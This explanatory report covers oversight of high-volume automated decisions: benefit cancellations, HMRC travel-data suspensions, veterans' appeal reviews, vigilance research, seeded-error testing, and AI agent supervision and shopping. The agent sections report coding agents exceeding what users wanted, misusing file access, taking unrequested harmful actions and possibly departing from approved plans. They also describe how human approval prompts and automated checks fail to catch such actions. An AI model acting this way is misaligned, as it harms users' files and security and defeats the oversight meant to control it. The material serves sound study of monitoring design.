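# Overseeing high-volume automated decisions: why case-by-case review fails, and how audits, disclosure rules and defaults work

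## What high-volume automated decisions are and who is meant to oversee them

An automated decision is a decision about a person or transaction that software makes or largely determines through a score or recommendation. Public agencies use such decisions to award and stop benefits, employers to sort job applicants, and banks to approve credit. Some of the software learns from data, and some follows fixed rules. For supervisors, the number of decisions often matters more than the kind of software. When a system decides hundreds of thousands of cases a year, nobody has time to review each one properly, yet much supervision still relies on someone doing so.

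The cancellation of unemployment benefits in Australia is an example of these decisions. Job seekers there must complete set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who keep missing them without a valid reason lose a week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself. Before that last step, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefit, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure on the computer system, which cancelled the payment at once without a separate decision by an official. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the office that handles complaints about Australia's federal government, describes how this worked until the government paused these cancellations in July 2024.

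In the other example, a programmer asks an AI agent on a private computer to repair some code and turns to something else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act with the tools available and observe the result. Many of its actions are commands that change files or send data somewhere. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default to approve such commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the prompts required dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users approved 97% of them. Since August 2026, new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

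Agent-mediated decisions are choices that an AI agent makes on a user's behalf, such as buying something, negotiating a price or running a command. TechRadar, in *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it*, reported a British trial in which an AI agent bought nine pizzas, paying directly from a bank account.

AI agents still make few purchases. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reported that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, but most of them probably wanted advice. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore,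 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Over the same days a year earlier, it had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. For now, automated decisions too numerous for people to review are easier to find among commands than among purchases.

### Software alone, and software with a signature

Sometimes software issues a decision before any person has seen it. In other cases, a person reads a score or recommendation from the software and then signs the decision. Requiring this step gives at least one person a chance to notice a mistake, but the signature does not establish whether the person or the software made the decision.

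In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm called HART, which rated suspects as a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement. An external audit it cites found that police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

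That 95% does not show on its own whether officers are showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a tool is nearly always right, careful officers will nearly always agree with it, and so will officers who have stopped reading the file. The EDPS does not class every recommendation tool as an automated decision system, but it advises organizations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran by itself. That is a good reason to count a decision as automated whenever software largely determines it, even if a person signs it.

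Many real arrangements divide the work between staff and software in less obvious ways. The Australian official decided whether a person had an excuse, and the software then decided whether to stop the payment. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and in 2025 it began a large search for claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' details with airline data and sent HMRC the names of people who seemed to have left. After a few early checks, HMRC staff opened an inquiry, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to the parent for proof of residence, so the data match largely determined whose payments they stopped. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted 23,794 of these inquiries.

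### Who does the checking

Oversight of such systems usually relies on case-by-case review, in which a person checks individual decisions before or after they take effect. It also relies on the people affected, who are supposed to notice mistakes and complain.

Case-by-case review has a problem of scale, which is simpler than legal scholars' usual worry about the reviewer's authority. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argued that people will always be limited in how many decisions they can review, while software makes more and more of them. Clyde added that an organization with enough reviewers to take responsibility for every decision as their own would not need the software. This goes a little too far, because checking a decision can take less time than making it, and an organization can choose to review only some of its cases. But it is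 a good answer to the promise that a person takes responsibility for every decision. Reviewers also miss errors in the cases they do review.

Organizations often rely on the people affected by automated decisions to check them, though they rarely say so. HMRC depends on parents to report changes in their circumstances, and may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. When it suspended payments in 2025, it left parents to prove that they still lived in Britain. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Users of AI agents are in a similar position. Major US banks are warning customers that they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*).

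In the British case, the complaints helped somewhat. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the inquiries and changed its procedure within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. But these parents could see that their money had stopped, and they could recognise the mistake because they knew where they lived. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that software has made a decision about them.

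Other remedies act on the whole system, or on the conditions under which it runs:

- A sample audit checks randomly chosen decisions in order to estimate the error rate of all of them.
- A mandated audit is an examination that a law requires, with set rules on who does it and what they report.
- A disclosure rule obliges an organization to tell affected people, regulators or the public about a system or a decision.
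- A default setting determines what happens when the user chooses nothing.
- Escalation sends selected cases from the machine to a person.
- A hard limit is a restriction built into a system that its operator cannot click past.
- A look-back correction finds and repairs all the past decisions that an error affected, once somebody has discovered the error.

Legislators have also tried to strengthen case-by-case review itself, by making human review a legal duty.

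### An example agency

A hypothetical benefits agency can be used to compare these remedies. It makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year, of which 2%, or 20,000, are wrong. A decision is wrong if a careful reviewer with the full file and a correct reading of the law would have decided otherwise. A careful review takes 15 minutes, so a reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year can complete 6,400 reviews.

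The agency and all its figures are invented. They are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and they describe no real system.

On average, the agency makes about 2,740 decisions a day. About 55 of them are wrong, and the agency sends these out with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

### A wrong case and a faulty system

The 20,000 errors may be unrelated slips, such as misread scans and mistyped incomes. They may also all come from a single rule that miscalculates the income of people who are paid every four weeks instead of monthly. Either way, each error is a wrong case, meaning one decision that should have gone the other way. If a single rule caused them all, the system is also faulty, meaning it has a rule, a data source or a procedure that produces wrong decisions for everyone who fits some pattern.

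The difference matters most when somebody finds an error. Correcting the case is enough if the error is an isolated slip, but if a rule caused it, the correction leaves 19,999 others as they were, and the rule will keep producing more. A reviewer looking at a single file may be unable to tell which kind of error it is.

The Australian cancellations are the clearest real example of a faulty system. Until April 2022 the law said that the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. But nobody changed the software, which went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure, and officials went on recording failures without considering those circumstances. The Ombudsman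 found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people, or about 36 a month if spread evenly.

That number is small by the example agency's standards, but the case shows that checking files one at a time can fail even when the checkers are diligent, because they may share the mistaken premise built into the software. Services Australia had a quality-checking system that looked for decisions without support in legislation. The Ombudsman thought it unlikely to have caught the problem, because the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. The employment department, which was responsible for the policy, tested whether its software matched its business rules, but could not satisfy the Ombudsman that these tests compared the software with the law. The error went undetected for about 17 months, until external lawyers noticed it while advising the department on something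 else.

High volume makes this kind of fault worse because the system quickly repeats the same flaw across many cases. In a 2024 pilot of the British search, experienced HMRC staff looked for signs of continuing employment in Britain before opening an inquiry, and this check removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. As a result, parents whom the check would have cleared lost their payments before it was done. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases in the rollout were confirmed as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Another 59% turned out to be eligible or dropped out because of employment checks. The two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone.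 The National Audit Office nonetheless concluded that HMRC had suspended payments for more eligible families than it needed to.

Each of those files could look ordinary. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out from a local airport, flown back to the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border by road. The airline data would show a departure and no return, just as they would for a family that had emigrated. An official reading one file would see reasonable grounds for suspicion. The official would have to compare many files to see that people living near a land border repeatedly came under suspicion.

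When HMRC restarted the search in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week. At that pace, the original 23,794 inquiries would have taken about nine years. The cap gives staff time to notice a flaw before it reaches thousands of families, though it doesn't make any single decision more accurate.

An error rate is just as hard to judge from a single file, because it describes all the decisions together. Suppose a manager at the example agency reviews 50 randomly chosen decisions perfectly, which takes twelve and a half hours. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the error rate doubled to 4%, that chance would still be about 13%.

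Monitoring an overall figure can also miss a problem that doesn't change that figure. In the 2025 rollout, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months covered in the pilot, a change HMRC had not planned. The proportion of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed the longer period only after the rollout had begun.

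## How much a review team can check and how much it misses

A review team can properly check only as many automated decisions as its time allows. Naito (2026) writes this limit as V × L ≤ C in *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for keeping AI output within what institutions can examine. V is the number of items that need review, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers catch fewer errors because they either leave some items unread or read each one less carefully.

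At the example agency, V is 1,000,000 decisions a year and L is 15 minutes, so reviewing every case would take 250,000 hours, or about 156 full-time reviewers. If the agency employs ten, they can review 64,000 cases a year, or 6.4% of the total. If it picks those cases at random, about 1,280 of them will be wrong, and flawless reviewers would find them all. The other 18,720 wrong decisions would go out unreviewed.

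Real reviewers also miss errors in the cases they read. The share they catch is their detection rate, and the number of errors they find is:

errors found = decisions × error rate × share reviewed × detection rate

At a detection rate of 50%, the ten reviewers find 640 errors. At 13.6%, they find 174, which is less than 1% of the year's total. The 13.6% rate comes from an Anthropic test of how often people stopped a dangerous command from an AI agent.

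| Reviewers | Cases reviewed | Errors found at 100% detection | At 50% | At 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64,000 | 1,280 | 640 | 174 |
| 156 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,720 |

Reviewing every decision would multiply the payroll by more than fifteen, and at the lowest detection rate, reviewers would still miss 17,280 errors.

The agency could instead ask its ten reviewers to look at every case, which would give them 58 seconds for each. Evidence from patent offices that Naito cites suggests that hurrying would make them more lenient. When a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

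When the workload is growing, extra staff also keep up for less time than one might expect. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling a team that can only just keep up lets it keep up for another 2.6 years. Naito applies this to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications. The problem matters less for a benefits agency, whose caseload depends mainly on how many people claim. Reviewing AI agents is more like reviewing patent applications, because one user can start several agents and each can issue hundreds of commands.

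### Why reviewers miss errors

People who watch for rare events notice fewer of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 1943 Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began to study why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

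*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports a more recent experiment that compared two versions of a task, one requiring frequent responses and one consisting mostly of watching. In the first block, which lasted less than two minutes, people missed 29% of targets in the busy version, which had 16, and 40% in the watching version, which had two. Misses in the busy version fell to about 17% over the first five blocks and then levelled off. In the watching version they rose throughout the experiment, reaching 76% by the last block. Each watching block had only two targets, so the figure for any single block is rough, and the overall rise is better evidence than the final 76%.

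Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025). Psychologists still dispute what declines. Tired watchers may become worse at telling a target from anything else. They may instead want stronger evidence before they speak up, or stop looking for a while, and in either of those cases they will also raise fewer false alarms. Counting false alarms can therefore help a manager work out why a team is missing more errors.

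People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals also show this low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

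If an agency improves its software, fewer decisions will be wrong, but reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the errors because of the low-prevalence effect.

The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts. Researchers have used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at, made them wait before answering, and split the image in half. Adding a second searcher helped in some experiments but not in others. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, that would help explain why a compulsory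 delay achieves so little, since attention can wander during the delay too.

These experiments resemble quick approvals more than casework. The students whom Becker and colleagues tested took about three seconds to decide that an image contained no target, which is close to approving a command on a screen but far from reading a benefits file for 15 minutes. Mackworth's double jumps also vanished at once, whereas a file stays open until its reader has finished with it. The direction of the results probably carries over to casework, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for it.

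Automation bias also affects people who are paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a paper on how to support people who supervise AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish it from anchoring, in which seeing the machine's answer first pulls a person's own judgment towards it. They cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are usually right, so a person can rely on them for months without learning where they fail.

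To measure automation bias, an agency can give the same wrong decisions to two groups of reviewers and show the software's recommendation to only one group. In an invented example with 100 wrong decisions, reviewers who see only the file catch 70, while those who also see the recommendation catch 45, so showing the recommendation leads reviewers to miss 25 more. An organization can run this comparison on its own staff in a few days. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them.

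Over time, reviewers may lose the skill the job requires. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. At the example agency, someone who used to calculate benefits by hand would know how to treat a four-weekly wage, but a recruit who has only confirmed the software's results may not.

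The evidence that AI erodes skill in this way is thinner than the evidence on vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A manager can't judge from brain connectivity whether someone can spot a miscalculated benefit.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's test measured detection directly, in a setting where several of these problems probably act together. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked with its programming agent in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the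 displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic has since made the default for many users, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the check had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and both missed 110. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands the check let through, they would have stopped six of them, or about 5%. A second reviewer adds a lot when the two make different mistakes, but these testers missed most of what the check missed.

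Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. The vigilance decrement would predict the testers' decline, but fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the swap was random.

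Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a change that its customers would notice. The testers' own files were also not at risk, and people protecting their own work might check more carefully. The company's data from real use are consistent with the experiment, though. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand, and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because different people may use the two modes for different work.

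The 89% does not hold everywhere, either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' 13.6% comes from people clicking through a stream of small requests, and a person who sets aside an hour for one important change may do much better.

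### Single commands, plans and finished work

People respond differently when an agent shows them a whole plan instead of a single command. Users of Anthropic's programming agent refuse 3% of its requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

These percentages don't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because many users probably reject a plan when they would simply prefer another approach. But a person who rejects four plans in ten is evidently reading them. Plans arrive less often than commands, come when the user has to think about the task anyway, and include the purpose of the steps as well as the steps.

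Even an attentive reviewer may also be unable to tell from a single command whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to people's files. It gives the example of an agent that asks to build a program from its source code, a routine task. If the project contains a malicious component, that command can secretly read the user's private access key and alter the computer's settings. The prompt shows only the ordinary build command, so it is reasonable for the reviewer to approve it.

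Their alternative is a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The system also showed agents the effects of their own commands, which let them detect and reverse the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed on hold and the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted their users less.

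The experiment does not show how often people would spot the harmful changes in those last three tasks. A final review also comes too late to prevent some harm, since nobody can take back a password an agent has already sent to a stranger. The system therefore still asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files. Approving a plan has a different weakness, because the agent may not follow it.

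For a benefits agency, the equivalent of a plan or a finished piece of work is a rule, or a batch of decisions that share a feature. A reviewer who checks one file affected by the rule that miscalculates four-weekly pay sees a plausible number. The pattern is much easier to notice when the reviewer sees 200 of these files together, with the old and new payments side by side. This also takes far less than the 50 hours needed for 200 separate 15-minute reviews, because the reviewer has only one question to answer.

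### Quality review of veterans' appeals

Giving skilled reviewers more time does not guarantee better decisions either. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, human judges rule on benefits disputes, most of them about disability compensation. Some 90 judges used to decide about 50,000 cases a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Because the selection was random, the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed cases can be compared as in an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison using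 nearly 600,000 cases and finds that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won a reversal.

During the same period, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. This suggests that the attorneys were passing many decisions that a court would not accept. It does not mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans and their lawyers presumably appeal the weakest ones.

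Ho and colleagues blame the design of the programme, which used the same review to correct errors and to produce the accuracy figure by which others judged the Board. A stricter reviewer would have improved the decisions but lowered the accuracy figure. David Ames, a co-author of the study, had run the Board's quality review office.

Some of this persisted long after the period they studied. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) is testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. It describes a team that still looked only for errors it considered "undebatable". Most of the team had to agree before it could report an error to the judge, who could then leave the draft unchanged. The Board did not monitor whether judges made the corrections. Over the previous three financial years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that reached it, often because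 the Board had not explained its findings well enough.

The number of errors repaired is the number found multiplied by the share of findings that lead to a correction. If the example agency's ten reviewers catch 50% of errors but caseworkers act on only half of their findings, the agency repairs 320 errors a year instead of 640. A narrow definition of error also lowers the detection rate, even if the reviewers are alert and know the law.

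### Testing a team with seeded errors

Many organizations track the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. This rate is easy to collect, but a low one proves neither that the software is good nor that the review is bad. If reviewers override 0.3% of decisions, the software may be wrong in 0.3% of cases, with the reviewers catching every error. Or it may be wrong in 2% of cases, with the reviewers catching 15% of the errors.

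A higher override rate can also be misleading, because reviewers sometimes change decisions that were right. Perfect reviewers at the example agency would override 2% of cases. If the ten reviewers catch half of the errors but also wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, their override rate is 1.98%, almost the same. Over a year, they would correct 640 errors and introduce 627 new ones, a net gain of only 13 correct decisions.

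To find the detection rate, an organization has to know which decisions are wrong before the reviewers see them. It can do this by placing known wrong decisions, called seeded errors, among the real ones. Airports in many countries test their screeners in a similar way. Software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training, as Becker and colleagues describe.

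The example agency could run such a test as follows:

1. It collects real errors from past complaints and appeals, sorts them by type, and builds 200 test files that contain them in realistic proportions.
2. It adds some difficult files in which the software was right, to measure how often reviewers change correct decisions.
3. It spreads the test files over the year and presents them exactly like other cases. Reviewers know that tests exist, but not which files they are.
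4. It removes every test file before the decision can take effect.
5. It counts the errors that reviewers caught, by type of error and by how long the reviewer had been working.

The team takes 50 hours to review the 200 files with errors. If the reviewers catch the errors in 90 of them, the estimated detection rate is 45%, and with a 95% margin of error the true rate lies between about 38% and 52%. That is precise enough to judge the team but not individual reviewers. A reviewer who receives 20 of the files and catches the errors in nine could have a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

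Spreading the files out matters because reviewers find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If the agency put all 200 seeded files into one month, nearly 6% of that month's cases would be wrong instead of 2%, and the agency would overestimate its detection rate for the rest of the year. Spread over a whole year, the same files raise the proportion only to 2.3%.

The same effect can be used to improve detection. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, in trials where only 10% of the images contained one. When they added 50 images with known targets and pointed out each target afterwards, the students found more of the targets in the original trials without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. The benefit was largest for the kind of target that students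 had often seen in the extra images, and it generalized poorly to the other kind. If an agency adds test cases that contain only mistyped incomes, its reviewers may therefore get better at finding those but not much better at finding other errors.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier series of seven experiments, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Seeded errors are better supported as a way to measure how much reviewers miss than as a way to help them miss less.

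Test files can include only the errors that their writers recognize. Before external lawyers noticed that the Australian benefit cancellations were unlawful, Services Australia would have included such a cancellation as a correct decision and marked down any reviewer who objected.

### Supporting reviewers better

Mitchell and colleagues accept most of the evidence against human review but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They think AI companies have put great effort into what agents can do and very little into what their supervisors need. They propose that developers and employers redesign the reviewer's job. Reviewers could record a judgment before seeing the machine's, and could approve related actions as a group. Employers could enforce breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and make sure that nobody reviews work they would benefit from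 approving.

Parts of this have good support. Mackworth found long ago that breaks and feedback work, and the history of the Board of Veterans' Appeals strongly supports separating error correction from performance targets. The paper also proposes planting errors in the review queue and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. But it is a position paper that collects ideas from other fields and adds a few new ones, without testing them on people who supervise AI agents. Nobody yet knows how much all these measures together would improve detection, or whether a rate of 13.6% would rise to 20% or to 80%.

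Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections. They doubt that better explanations from the software would solve the problem, because people seldom study explanations closely and a wrong but fluent one can increase misplaced trust. They also doubt that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also warn that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure.

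The extra time the new procedures take is another difficulty, though not necessarily a decisive one. Suppose they lengthen each review at the example agency from 15 minutes to 20. The ten reviewers then complete 48,000 cases a year instead of 64,000, and those cases contain 960 errors. To find as many errors as before, the reviewers need to raise their detection rate only from 13.6% to about 18%. If better support raises it to 50%, they find 480 errors instead of 174. An agency with poor detection should therefore usually accept slower reviews if they are markedly better. But even flawless reviewers would find no more than those 960 errors, because they would not open the other 952,000 cases.

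## What the people affected can check for themselves

At 15 minutes a case, the example agency's ten reviewers leave 936,000 decisions a year unopened. Each of these still reaches a claimant, who knows their own circumstances better than any reviewer does and can notice that a child has been left out or a payment has stopped. A fault in the system is much harder for claimants to notice, because each receives one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

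A claimant paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so one month usually contains two. The rule that miscalculates four-weekly pay might treat that month as one of double income and cut the benefit. The cut looks normal to the claimant, who did receive two pay packets. To see the problem, the claimant would need to know what happened to a neighbour who earns the same amount but is paid monthly.

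Checking a decision also tends to take more effort than it is worth to the person affected. Suppose checking takes an evening, and a wrong decision costs the claimant $300 on average. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the evening's work is worth an average of $6, even to someone who catches every error. Most people will reasonably decide not to check. If one claimant exposes a rule that caused all 20,000 errors, the other 19,999 people benefit too, but none of them shares the work unless they bring a claim together.

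### A market with unequal agents

People can miss a disadvantage even when they are trading their own belongings for real money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell for them for a week. Each employee had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling the AI model Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

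Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every employee had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees did not know how the markets differed or which one would decide the real exchange of goods. The real exchange followed one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

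Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Using all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic compared prices for the same items and estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so employees could not easily have made up for a weaker model with better instructions.

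Afterwards, the employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. These ratings could still be right even if some employees were at a disadvantage. Someone who pays $22 for a lamp may be right to call the price fair, but they can't tell from the deal itself that another agent would have got the lamp for less.

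The survey also showed the employees their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. A split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time if people had no preference. But 28 people are too few to show that they could not tell the difference. A standard test would have ruled out chance only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, and the result is compatible with anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80% of people truly preferring Opus.

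In this pilot, volunteers from the company that makes the agents traded small items with colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The experiment randomized which model each person got but not the deals, and Anthropic notes that it may have overstated the price effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The results are good evidence that an agent can cost its user money without the user complaining, but weak evidence of how much people would lose in an ordinary market.

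### How many purchases it takes to notice

Even a customer who suspected that an agent was overpaying, and kept careful records, would struggle to confirm it. The customer would have to compare the average price each of two agents paid, and prices vary for many reasons besides the agent. The number of purchases needed from each agent is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

δ is the true difference between the agents' average prices, and σ is the standard deviation of prices, which measures how widely they vary. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the $2.45 difference from Project Deal and an assumed standard deviation of $15, n is about 590.

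A customer comparing two agents would need 590 purchases by each, which would take more than 11 years if each agent bought one thing a week. After ten purchases by each, the customer could reliably detect only a difference of about $19 or more, nearly the average price of an item in Anthropic's market.

An auditor with pooled records can get enough data quickly. A marketplace that handles 10,000 agent purchases a day, split evenly between the two agents, collects the necessary 1,180 records in under three hours. The auditor can also compare prices for the same item, which removes much of the variation. If those prices have a standard deviation of only $5, about 65 purchases by each agent are enough.

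Outside an experiment, customers choose their own agents, and those who pay for a stronger one may also shop in different places. Even with more records, the auditor has to assign agents at random or match purchases closely to separate the agent's effect from the customer's.

Shoppers can sometimes detect price differences by pooling their observations. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes tests with 437 shoppers in four cities. In each test, shoppers added the same groceries from the same store to their carts on Instacart, a delivery service, at the same time. Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Fortune (2025) reported that eggs at one Washington supermarket had five prices, including $3.99 and $4.69 a dozen. Instacart said it had offered the prices at random and would no longer support such price tests. No shopper could have discovered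 the differences alone, since $4.69 is an unremarkable price for eggs. The shoppers also needed three organizations to coordinate them.

### What sways a shopping agent

Customers who delegate the whole purchase see even less, because they may never look at the products the agent passed over. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose in a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, shuffling the positions and varying prices, ratings and labels. All three models in the main test chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 tended to choose from the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it.

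Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. After an update, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so even a customer who had worked out the earlier pattern would have had to start again.

Newer results suggest that list position has less effect on more capable models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 hotel choices. Five of the weaker models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, while the others mostly responded to price and quality. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because position can decide a close choice without deciding every choice. Offers that arrive one after another may be a bigger problem. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), leading models of the time showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results,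 but every model took the first offer it received at least 60% of the time.

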